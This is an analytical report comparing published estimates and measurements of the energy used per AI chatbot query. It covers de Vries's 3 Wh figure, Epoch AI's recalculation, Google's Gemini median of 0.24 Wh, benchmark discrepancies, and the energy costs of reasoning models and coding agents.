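The "ten times" figure began as a remark about money. In February 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Reuters story, carried by FBC News as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), is about the expense of chips, which Hennessy expected to fall quickly.

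A ratio of costs is weak evidence of a ratio of electricity use. Patel and Ahmad estimated that ChatGPT's hardware cost $694,444 a day. At 6 cents per kWh, de Vries's 564 MWh a day would cost about $34,000, or 5% of that. The cost ratio is also uncertain, because the same Reuters story quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of about a fifth of a cent per Google search, and Patel and Ahmad's 0.36 cents per ChatGPT response is less than twice as much.

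The other number in the multiplication is Google's own figure for the energy used per search, published during a dispute much like the later ones about AI. In January 2009 newspapers were repeating a claim that a typical search produced 7 grams of CO2 and used half the energy needed to boil a kettle. eWeek, in *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims*, traced the 7 grams to Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist at Harvard. Google (2009) replied on its blog that a search used 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, including the energy used to build the search index. The post gives no breakdown and does not mention cooling.

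De Vries multiplied this 14-year-old figure by ten and got 3 Wh, which seemed to confirm the estimate of 2.9 Wh. Nobody outside Google knows how much energy a search uses now. Epoch AI points out that it could be less, because chips have improved, or more, because searches have become more complex and often include AI summaries.

### Epoch AI's recalculation

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated the energy used by a typical text query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, starting from the computation needed for one answer rather than from a count of servers.

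1. A typical answer has 500 output tokens. A large collection of real chatbot conversations averaged a little over 260, so this is deliberately high.
2. GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters. OpenAI has not published the size. Epoch AI took the top of its own range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of them work on any one token, as in many recent models.
3. Each active parameter needs about two FLOP per token, so 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOP.
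4. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and would finish in 0.1 seconds. At 10% utilisation it needs about one second.
5. With its share of the server and the data centre, an H100 can draw up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh.

Epoch AI checked the 10% utilisation against prices. Companies selling access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens, and an H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent. A company breaking even at those prices would use 1.75 chip-hours per million tokens. That is 129 trillion FLOP per second, or 13% of the peak speed in step 4. If the companies made a profit, their chips ran faster than this and each query used less energy.

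### The sources of the tenfold gap

Epoch AI's staff considered the token count the most important reason for the difference from de Vries's figure. They also mentioned the newer chip, the smaller model and de Vries's use of full rated power. Reworking both calculations in the same units gives the size of each effect:

| Input | De Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per query | 2,000 | 500 | 4.0 |
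| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 |
| Chip time per 10¹⁴ FLOP of output | 1.8 s (A100) | 1.0 s (H100) | 1.8 |
| Power per chip | 813 W | 1,050 W | 0.77 |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.29 Wh | 9.9 |

The longer answer and the larger model together account for a factor of seven. The ratio for chip time is small considering that an H100's peak speed is about three times an A100's. Epoch AI's 10% utilisation cancels much of that advantage, even though de Vries's chip time includes idle hours and the time spent processing each question.

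The input length is unclear. Patel and Ahmad gave a "sequence length of 4k", which Epoch AI took to mean 4,000 input tokens on top of the 2,000 output tokens. If the phrase covered both input and output, the input was about 2,000 tokens.

The power assumptions narrowed the gap between the two estimates. De Vries used the full rated power, which made his result 1.4 times what it would have been at Epoch AI's 70%. But Epoch AI's newer estimate has more watts per chip, because an H100 server draws more power than an A100 server and Epoch AI also allowed for cooling.

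The ratio of 9.9 compares two estimates for services two years apart, so it does not measure the error in the earlier one. Replacing only the 2,000 tokens in de Vries's calculation with 500 gives about 0.7 Wh per query for ChatGPT in early 2023. On that basis, his estimate was about four times too high when he published it. The remaining factor of 2.5 reflects differences in the model, the chips and the assumptions about how the chips are used.

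### How far the result can move

Epoch AI's staff wrote that other reasonable inputs could put the figure anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 Wh. The following variations on their calculation cover that range:

| Change to Epoch AI's inputs | Wh per query |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| 260 output tokens | 0.15 |
| 37 billion active parameters, as in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 |
| 20% utilisation | 0.15 |
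| 5% utilisation | 0.58 |
| 2,000 output tokens | 1.2 |
| 2,000 output tokens and 175 billion parameters | 2.0 |
| The same, at 5% utilisation | 4.1 |

Long inputs raise the figure further. Epoch AI assumed that the energy needed to read a very long input grows with the square of its length, because the model compares every token with every other. An input of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, raises the estimate to around 2.5 Wh per query, and 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40 Wh. The model does this work only once per document, even if the user asks several questions about it, and newer methods probably reduce the work.

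*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) repeats the same calculation with 1.32 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 132 times Epoch AI's figure, and gets 39 Wh. This result follows directly from the larger input, but the paper treats it as further support for its high emissions estimates.

A report about OpenAI's hardware is harder to reconcile with the estimate of 0.3 Wh per query. In July 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a news report, based on an unnamed source, that chips equivalent to 290,000 A100s were serving ChatGPT (Willison, 2024). That is roughly 90,000 H100s. By December 2024 users were sending a billion messages a day, which at 0.3 Wh each would take 12.5 megawatts, or about 12,000 H100s at Epoch AI's figure for power per chip. If all 90,000 H100s had drawn that power around the clock, each message would have used more than 2 Wh.

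ChatGPT's chips almost certainly did not all run at full power answering text questions. A service needs spare chips for its busiest hours, idle chips draw far less power, and some of the fleet would have handled images, voice and long documents. Still, an estimate of 0.3 Wh can be right for a typical text question even if such questions account for only a small part of ChatGPT's electricity use.

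### Estimates from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated energy per query from response times rather than FLOP counts. They took the times from public speed tests of commercial models, then multiplied them by one request's share of the server's power and by the data centre's PUE.

The estimate for GPT-4o was based on a server with eight H100-class chips handling eight requests at once. Each request's share of the power is about 650 watts, or 730 watts including data center overhead at Microsoft's PUE of 1.12. The estimated energy for a 100-token question with a 300-token answer was 0.42 Wh, which implies a response time of about two seconds.

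Jegham and colleagues' figure looks close to Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, but it is for a shorter answer, and per output token it is 2.4 times as high. For long inputs, their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. With 10,000 input tokens, they got 1.8 Wh for 1,500 output tokens, while Epoch AI got 2.5 Wh for 500.

The estimate depends heavily on batch size, the number of requests processed together, which outsiders cannot see. Jegham and colleagues chose 8 as the middle of a plausible range of 4 to 16. According to their test, a batch of 16 would cut the energy per query by 43%, to about 0.24 Wh, while a batch of 4 would raise it to nearly 0.8 Wh.

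Estimating energy from response speed can also mislead. Jegham and colleagues estimated that a short query uses 1.10 Wh on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 Wh on Llama 3.3 70B. Both are Meta models with 70 billion parameters, and the method assigns them the same share of a server, so the whole 4.5-fold difference comes from how fast the public services responded. A slow response may mean an inefficient service, but it may equally mean a large batch, which lowers the energy per request while making each user wait longer.

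The same ambiguity affects GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model. Jegham and colleagues noticed that it was slower than GPT-4o, concluded that it ran on older A100 chips, and estimated that it used the same 0.42 Wh. Epoch AI's staff also noticed that it was slower, but suggested that OpenAI might be trading speed for lower cost.

Calculated energy figures for Llama 3.3 70B differ widely, even though the model's size is public. *How Hungry is AI?* implies about 3.0 joules per output token, and Epoch AI's method gives 1.5. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which calculates energy from the number of parameters alone, gives 0.22. To match that last figure, an H100 drawing its rated power would have to run at about 45% of its peak speed, with no energy counted for the rest of the server or cooling.

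In the *TokWatt* database, Bahi (2026) converted 134 published estimates to a common boundary and estimated that a short chatbot answer uses 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Jegham and colleagues supplied 91 of the 134 entries. Bahi limited their weight for short answers, where they account for three of the seven entries behind the 0.34 Wh figure. The set excludes estimates from before 2025, including de Vries's.

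### A bottle of water per email

The Washington Post published a much larger overestimate in September 2024. In *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, Verma and Tan reported that ChatGPT used 519 millilitres of water and 140 Wh of electricity to write a 100-word email with GPT-4. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, had done the calculation. Fortune repeated the water figure, and TechRepublic repeated both figures in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*.

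The most detailed rebuttal came from an OpenAI employee who blogs as hauntsaninja and disclosed the connection. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025) traces the article's method to a paper by Ren and colleagues, which cites OpenAI's 2020 figure for GPT-3 of 0.004 kWh per page of text. A page is about 600 tokens and the email about 120, so the email should take 0.8 Wh. The Post's figure is 175 times that, and hauntsaninja found no explanation for the difference. Because OpenAI's prices for models of GPT-4's quality had since fallen sixfold, hauntsaninja multiplied 175 by six and claimed that the Post's figure was about 1,000 times too high.

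Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 used about 2 Wh for a 300-token answer, or roughly 0.8 Wh for 120 tokens. The Post's figure for GPT-4 was therefore too high by a factor closer to 175 than 1,000. The larger factor also includes efficiency gains in later models.

A second argument in the rebuttal has the same problem. At 6 cents per kWh, the Post's figure implies 0.84 cents of electricity per email, while OpenAI charged 0.06 to 0.12 cents for that much text from GPT-4o. At GPT-4's original price, about six times higher, the text would have cost 0.72 cents. It is still implausible that electricity alone would exceed the price, but the difference is much smaller.

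Ren and colleagues calculate water use by multiplying electricity use by a fixed number of litres per kWh, so any error in the electricity estimate carries over to the water estimate. Andy Masley reports second-hand, in an interview in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), that the researcher behind the water figure thought it reasonable at the time but no longer agrees with it. Masley estimates that current models use about thirty times less water per prompt, a much smaller correction than hauntsaninja's.

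### News articles and official reports

By 2025 the 3 Wh figure was the standard one in the press. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and classified 100 of the articles it returned, all published by 11 April 2025:

| Content of the article | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
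| Another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22% |
| Global figures for data centres only | 11% |
| Other topics, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek | 8% |
| An explicit call for caution or transparency | 5% |

The first two groups make up the 75% of articles that gave an estimate without mentioning its uncertainty or citing a source. Luccioni and colleagues suspect that many of the "other" figures, such as comparisons with light bulbs or American homes, were the 3 Wh estimate converted into other terms. Nine percent of the articles repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. Emma Strubell, whose 2019 study was the source of that claim, is one of Luccioni's three co-authors.

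Searching for those words favours articles that give a number per query, so the 53% does not describe all reporting on AI and energy, though it does suggest what a curious reader would have found. Epoch AI's recalculation had been public for about two months when the search ended, too little time to change much in a collection that included older articles.

Luccioni and colleagues also found the estimate in an article in *Nature*, on the American radio network NPR, and in a 2024 white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body. A utility planner could read the figure in a technical report and have no reason to suspect that it was based on an assumed answer length and a remark about costs.

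According to Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA's 2026 report on AI now quotes the companies' own figures of 0.24 Wh for Google's Gemini and about 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. Jegham and colleagues did not use de Vries's 3 Wh, but they still compared their 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o query with the 2009 figure of 0.30 Wh for a Google search, and concluded that the query used about 40% more.

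## Energy per query, measured on test machines and in production

Measuring a model's energy use removes the guesses about power, model size and chip speed that made earlier estimates differ tenfold. But whoever runs the test still decides how many requests the machine handles at once, how long the answers are, and whether to count the energy used by the chips alone or by the whole building. Published measurements for one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, range from 0.04 to 4.91 Wh per query, a 120-fold difference, and each may be accurate for the conditions tested.

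### Why the number of simultaneous requests matters

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. If the chip handles a single request, it spends most of its time waiting for that data. Batching 64 requests lets it fetch the parameters once and use them 64 times. The chip also draws some power whether or not it is computing, and a full batch spreads that power over more answers.

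Batch size is limited because larger batches make each user wait longer for each token, and every request needs memory for its own text. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on two generations of Nvidia chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token three- to fivefold. Memory often set the limit. One H100 had room for only 64 simultaneous requests to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, while two had room for 2,048. Using two H100s cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%, even with twice as many chips to power.

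Batch size can reverse the effect of a measure meant to save energy. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised energy use by a median of 30% in batches of 8 to 16 requests, but lowered it by 11% in batches of 65 to 256.

Traffic affects energy per query for the same reason. Morrison and colleagues sent 100 requests to a one-billion-parameter model, first all at once and then at eight per second. Sending them at eight per second used 14 times as much GPU energy, because the machine ran for 13 times as long. Both measurements imply a power draw of about 15 kilowatts, which is far too much for so small a model, so the absolute figures are probably wrong. An error in the units would not change the ratio.

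### BLOOM's 18 days

The figure of 4 Wh per request for BLOOM depended heavily on its server's light traffic. Luccioni and colleagues ran the model on a rented Google Cloud server with 16 A100 chips and logged its energy use for about 18 days. A request arrived every six or seven seconds on average, and the server answered each one separately. Each chip drew between 78 and 171 watts, below its rated 400 watts.

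The server still used 0.28 kWh in ten-minute periods with almost no requests, so about three quarters of its energy went to keeping the model in memory. That comes to about 3 Wh per request, plus 1 Wh for answering it. With twice the traffic, the same server running the same model would have used about 2.5 Wh per request.

The 4 Wh figure may be an overestimate. The tracking software, CodeCarbon, attributed 207 of the 914 kWh to the server's ordinary memory, using a fixed allowance of about 500 watts around the clock. Kocher and colleagues found this allowance to be far too high on their own server. Leaving memory out gives 3.1 Wh.

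In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) later tested 88 smaller and more specialised models under similar conditions. They ran requests one at a time on a single A100 in an eight-chip server, and their totals include the idle power of the other seven chips. Generating text took an average of 0.047 Wh per request for answers only ten tokens long, or about 17 joules per token (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules).

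### LLaMA-65B in large batches

In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran 4,096 prompts through LLaMA-65B, an earlier Meta model, in batches of 64 to 512 and measured 3 to 4 joules per output token. Elsworth and colleagues, in Google's study of its own chatbot, convert this to about 0.3 Wh per response, which implies a response of roughly 300 tokens.

This figure covers only the GPUs and leaves out the servers' processors, fans and cooling. Samsi and colleagues also limited each chip to 250 watts, which affects the result. In a separate test on four A100s, lowering the limit from 250 to 175 watts cut energy use by 23% and slowed the model by only 7%.

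Elsworth's team describes the test machines as highly utilised, but the machines' power draw suggests otherwise. Eight V100 chips together drew about 300 watts, less than 40 watts each, although an on-chip counter showed them busy about 95% of the time. The model was spread over four servers connected by an ordinary network, so the chips may have spent much of that time waiting for each other. At 300 watts and 3.5 joules per token, the system produced about 86 tokens per second, or little more than one per second for each of 64 users, which is too slow for a commercial chatbot.

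### Two public leaderboards

AI Energy Score rates models from one to five stars, much as an appliance label does. Its test runs 1,000 prompts per task through each model on Nvidia H100 chips and ranks the models by the energy their GPUs use. The test uses a batch size of one so that every model faces the same conditions. This is reasonable for a ranking, but a commercial service would seldom use a batch size of one.

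The fixed batch size inflates the measured energy per query of large models in particular. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Yi-1.5-34B, which fits on one H100, used 0.056 Wh per query. Llama 3.1 70B, about twice as large, used 1.72 Wh, 31 times as much. It needs several chips, and with only one request in progress, most of them were probably idle at any given moment.

The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan, simulates a busy service. It runs models on vLLM, a program that companies use to serve them, and adds requests until the batch is full. It then divides the energy used from that point on by the number of tokens produced. Across the models in the 2026 study, an ordinary chat answer averaged 717 tokens and used 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh.

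ML.ENERGY's figures are biased low, the opposite of those from single-request tests. The 0.05 Wh is based on the most efficient configuration found for each model, at full load on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Operators of a real service can't always use that configuration, because demand varies and users need quick answers. The benchmark also counts only the GPUs, which Chung and colleagues put at 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Including the rest would multiply the figure by 1.4 to 2.

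### Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.04 to 4.91 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues pointed out a sixfold gap between two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, 1.72 Wh per prompt and 0.28 Wh. The higher figure matches AI Energy Score's, and the lower one must be from ML.ENERGY, the only other benchmark in their comparison recent enough to include the model.

The gap has since grown. Microsoft researchers collected newer results in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). ML.ENERGY's third version gives only 0.04 Wh for the same model. The highest figure comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI Energy Score and tested seven models in August 2025 on a server with eight A100s.

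| Test of Llama 3.1 70B | Wh per query | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 4.91 | Eight A100s, answers of 25 tokens |
| AI Energy Score | 1.72 | H100s, one request at a time, GPUs only |
| ML.ENERGY, earlier version | 0.28 | Batched requests, GPUs only |
| ML.ENERGY, version 3.0 | 0.04 | Four H100s, full batches, answers averaging 361 tokens, GPUs only |

The test with the shortest answers has the highest energy use. The Hugging Face figure is about 700 joules per output token, and the latest ML.ENERGY figure is about 0.4 joules. Results also differed widely for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 15 billion parameters, in two tests with ties to the same company. It used 4.03 Wh on the eight-chip server and 0.029 Wh on the AI Energy Score leaderboard. The hardware and prompts differed, but a 140-fold difference reflects how the testers ran the model much more than the model itself.

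Batching explains only part of the 43-fold gap between AI Energy Score and the latest ML.ENERGY result. The serving software and the length of the answers also differ. ML.ENERGY's result fell sevenfold between versions, although the model had not changed.

### Google's measurement of its own service

In August 2025 Google became the first large provider to publish a per-prompt figure along with the method behind it. Elsworth and colleagues, all Google employees, listed every model that works on a prompt to the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify prompts and choose which model should answer. They identified the machines running those models and recorded their power at the power supplies, which includes power that a chip's own sensor doesn't measure. They added the energy used by machines held in reserve for busy periods or breakdowns, multiplied by the PUE of each data centre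 campus, and divided the total by the number of prompts. Each measurement covered at least a day.

For May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| The servers' processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
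| Total | 0.24 | |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh to show what a typical benchmark would have found. It counts only the accelerators, and only in the tenth of Google's data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Counting the rest of the machinery raises the figure by a factor of 1.7, and including the less efficient data centres raises it by a further factor of 1.4.

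Google's study leaves out the network between the user and the data centre, the user's phone or computer, and the training of the models. It also leaves out network equipment inside the data centre, because the researchers judged its share of the energy negligible for a text prompt.

### What the median hides

Google's median is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and went up the list until they had covered half of all prompts. They reported the average for the model they had reached.

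Suppose a service has two models. A small one answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, and a large one answers the other 40% at 3 Wh each. The median by this method is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.34 Wh. Google has not published its average, so nobody outside the company can calculate Gemini's total electricity use from the median and the number of prompts.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, either very long or handled by little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The average would therefore be a poor guide to a typical user's consumption. That justifies publishing the median but not withholding the average, which someone planning a power supply needs.

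Oviedo and colleagues also object that Google did not publish the length of its prompts and answers, the chips it used or the mix of models. Without token counts, outsiders can't tell whether 0.24 Wh reflects an efficient service or short answers. The figure covers only text, not images or video. Chung and colleagues call it the most comprehensive measurement available, but point out that a result from a company's internal systems is hard to apply elsewhere.

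### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Two months before Google's study, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. The post did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the number. Elsworth and colleagues noted that the post gives no measurement boundary, and Oviedo and colleagues could not tell whether the figure was a measurement or an estimate.

If "average" means the total divided by the number of queries, Altman's figure includes the long, energy-intensive queries that have little effect on Google's median. At the 2.5 billion queries a day that Oviedo and colleagues give for July 2025, total use would then be 850 MWh a day, or a constant 35 MW. If Altman meant a typical query, the total could be several times higher.

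OpenAI did not follow the post with a per-query energy figure for any model in the GPT-5 series, according to an article by Brainpool AI, a company that writes about AI's energy use. The article appeared after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Measurements of an open model provide a rough check on both companies' figures. ML.ENERGY measured a median of 0.21 Wh, counting only the GPUs, for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its generation, with answers averaging 367 tokens. Multiplying by 1.7, the ratio of total to accelerator energy at Google, gives 0.36 Wh. A figure between 0.2 and 0.4 Wh is therefore believable for an ordinary text answer from a large model on a busy service in 2025.

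### Microsoft's simulation

Oviedo and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, arrived at a similar figure without measuring a service. They began with published benchmarks of how many tokens per second a fully loaded server with eight H100 chips can produce. Energy per query is then

Energy (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3.6

where dividing by 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the answer length, power and PUE at random from plausible ranges. The median answer was 300 tokens, and the server drew around 70% of its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median came to 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

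They concluded that figures from tests without batching or proper serving software were 4 to 20 times too high:

| Figure | Model | Published Wh, adjusted | Simulated Wh | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| IEA, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 3.6 |

Oviedo and colleagues helped produce both numbers in each ratio. They reduced the published figures to what they thought the models would have used with 8-bit numbers, which for AI Energy Score meant dividing 1.72 by 1.7. But Chung and colleagues found that using 8-bit numbers can take more energy in small batches, so there may have been no saving to allow for. Without the adjustment, the ratio for Llama 3.1 70B would be 19 instead of 11.

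The simulation can also underestimate energy use. For Mixtral 8×22B it gives 0.06 Wh, including the whole server and cooling. An earlier version of ML.ENERGY measured 0.11 Wh for the GPUs alone, after the same 8-bit adjustment and with somewhat longer answers. The simulated figure should have been higher because it covers more equipment. Oviedo and colleagues count this as agreement because 0.11 is at the very edge of their middle range, but that range is so wide that agreement is weak evidence of the simulation's accuracy.

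The paper's summary gives average energy use only as a total, an estimated 0.73 GWh a day for a billion ordinary queries. That is 0.73 Wh per query, 2.4 times the median of 0.31 Wh. The average is higher partly because a few long answers use a lot of energy, and partly because the total includes 31% extra for spare machines, networking and uneven demand. Multiplying the median by a billion therefore gives less than half of the paper's modeled total.

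Oviedo and colleagues also compare their 0.31 Wh with de Vries's 2.9 Wh and attribute the gap to an outdated estimate without batching. But de Vries's inputs suggest that his estimate did include batching. His 2.9 Wh for 2,000 tokens is 5.2 joules per token for a model with 175 billion parameters. Samsi and colleagues measured 3 to 4 joules per token for a model about a third of that size, even in batches of 64, so the servers de Vries assumed could only have been that efficient with batching. His figure is also an average over all requests, so it is better compared with 0.73 Wh, which reduces the ratio from 9 to 4.

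### Was 3 Wh wrong in 2023?

De Vries's estimate for ChatGPT in early 2023 is about ten times the company figures of 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, which are for mid-2025. The gap may reflect efficiency gains rather than an error in the estimate, since Google cut its energy per prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

The paper gives the ratio but no energy figure for May 2024. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh, nearly three times de Vries's estimate for a rival service a year earlier. The emissions data confirm that the ratio applies to the full 0.24 Wh and not the narrower 0.10 Wh. Emissions from electricity fell 47-fold to 0.023 grams, so they started at about 1.08 grams. At Google's 2023 carbon intensity of 135 grams per kWh after clean energy purchases, that also corresponds to about 8 Wh.

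Google's researchers computed the median the same way in both months, but a different model may have served the middle prompt. In the example of the two models, if the small model's share of prompts rises from 40% to 60% over a year, the median falls from 3 Wh to 0.24 Wh, a 12-fold drop, while the average falls by less than a third. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, and the improvements they list include replacing large models with smaller ones trained to imitate them. Part of the 33-fold fall therefore comes from a change in which model answers an ordinary question.

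Google's figure of 8 Wh for its median prompt in May 2024 is also surprisingly large. At the 1,050 watts that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 and its share of the data centre, 8 Wh would run one chip for 27 seconds, while Epoch AI estimated about one second for a GPT-4o answer. Either the median prompt went to a very large model, or the service was still running inefficiently. In both cases, the figure would be weak evidence about ChatGPT's energy use. But it is based on metered energy from a working service, and it shows that several watt-hours per prompt was possible at a major company a year after the period de Vries described.

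| Compared with 2.9 Wh | Wh per query | 2.9 Wh divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, median, May 2025 | 0.24 | 12 |
| Altman, "average", June 2025 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, simulated average with spare capacity | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| De Vries's calculation with 500-token answers, early 2023 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Luccioni and colleagues, BLOOM without batching, 2022 | 3.96 | 0.73 |
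| Elsworth and colleagues, implied median, May 2024 | 8 | 0.37 |

None of these figures is a measurement of ChatGPT in early 2023, and no such measurement has been published, so the original estimate's error can't be calculated. The strongest reason to think the estimate was too high is still its assumed answer length of 2,000 tokens, which by itself could have made it four to six times too high when it was published. Google's 8 Wh figure makes it less certain that the estimate was too high, because the other inputs could have been too low.

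The 3 Wh figure was probably too high in 2023, but the evidence that it was about ten times too high for an ordinary text question applies only to 2025. Much of the error by journalists and planners who still quoted it that year came from using a two-year-old estimate as if it were current.

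## Reasoning, agents and video

Google's 0.24 Wh and Altman's 0.34 Wh are for a text question and its answer. Such figures can go out of date even if the hardware stays the same, because people start using the service for longer work. The IEA finds that generating video, reasoning through a problem or carrying out a task as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. An agent is a program in which a model works through a job in many steps, running tools as it goes. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Fast Company Middle East that most AI use had been simple conversation a year earlier, but agents now increasingly dominate.

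### Why longer answers use more energy

Chips compute with all of a model's active parameters for every token they generate, so a 5,000-token answer needs roughly ten times the computation of a 500-token one. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that text uses energy even if the user never sees it.

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on competition maths problems with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the average output rose from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens, and the energy used by the whole server rose from 50 to 87 Wh per problem. Energy per token changed by less than 1%.

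Their server handled one request at a time. On a busy server, energy rises faster than the token count, because long answers take up more memory and so allow only smaller batches. Chung and colleagues measured this for another open model, Qwen 3 32B, on one Nvidia B200 chip:

| | Chat | Hard problems, with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
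| Energy per token at that batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer, GPU only | 0.026 Wh | 0.61 Wh | 23 |

Across all the models they tested, the hard problems took 25 times as much energy per answer as chat.

Oviedo and colleagues extended their simulation to answers with a median of 5,000 tokens and got 3.91 Wh per query, 13 times their figure for short answers. The middle half of the results lay between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. They assumed that the server runs at the same speed however long the answer is, which they acknowledge probably makes the estimate too low.

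DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, used a median of 7.45 Wh per problem in ML.ENERGY's tests on B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied this by 2.8, the B200's gain in speed per chip over the older H100, to get 20.9 Wh for the H100. This overstates the difference in energy use because a B200 also draws more power. In the same paper, they put the gain per watt at 1.5 to 2.5, which would give 11 to 19 Wh. Chung and colleagues found that B200s typically used 35% less energy per token than H100s, which suggests a figure near the lower end of that range.

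Outsiders have only estimates of how much energy commercial reasoning models use. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing agents' carbon emissions, uses an earlier study's figure of 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. That is 81 joules per output token, nearly three times what Luo and colleagues' server used without batching. Either the 1,500 tokens leave out a great deal of hidden reasoning, or the estimate is much too high. Bahi gives a reference value of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, but nine of the ten estimates behind that value come from Jegham and colleagues, who inferred energy from response times.

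### Long inputs

A model reads its input in parallel, so a short question adds little to the energy of the answer, but a long document can add much more. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates that an input of 100,000 tokens raises the energy of a query from 0.3 Wh to almost 40 Wh.

Speed tests that Oviedo and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 405B also show server time per request rising steeply with input length. On a fully loaded server with eight H100s, a request with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens takes up about 0.55 seconds of the server's time. With 20,000 input tokens and the same output length, it takes 5.4 seconds. Their main simulation fixes the input at 500 tokens, so the 3.91 Wh figure does not cover long documents or large amounts of code.

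Services reduce this work through prompt caching, which stores the results of processing a text. When the same text comes up again, the model doesn't have to reprocess it, but it still has to go through the stored results for every new token it generates.

### Coding agents

A coding agent calls the model after each step, and each call includes the whole conversation so far, with the files and test results the agent has collected. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent has 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. About 93% of the context comes from the cache.

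An estimate that counts only output tokens can miss most of the energy a coding agent uses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 993 million tokens in the logs, 94.8% were cached text that the model reread. The calculator EcoLogits, which ignores input tokens, gives about 10 kWh for this work. The paper's own method, which includes the energy of rereading cached text, gives 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh.

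Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, took a third approach and guessed the energy for each kind of token from Epoch AI's work and Anthropic's prices. Bahi lists the figures as 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached input tokens. Applying them to the engineer's logs, and counting newly stored text as new input, gives about 63 kWh.

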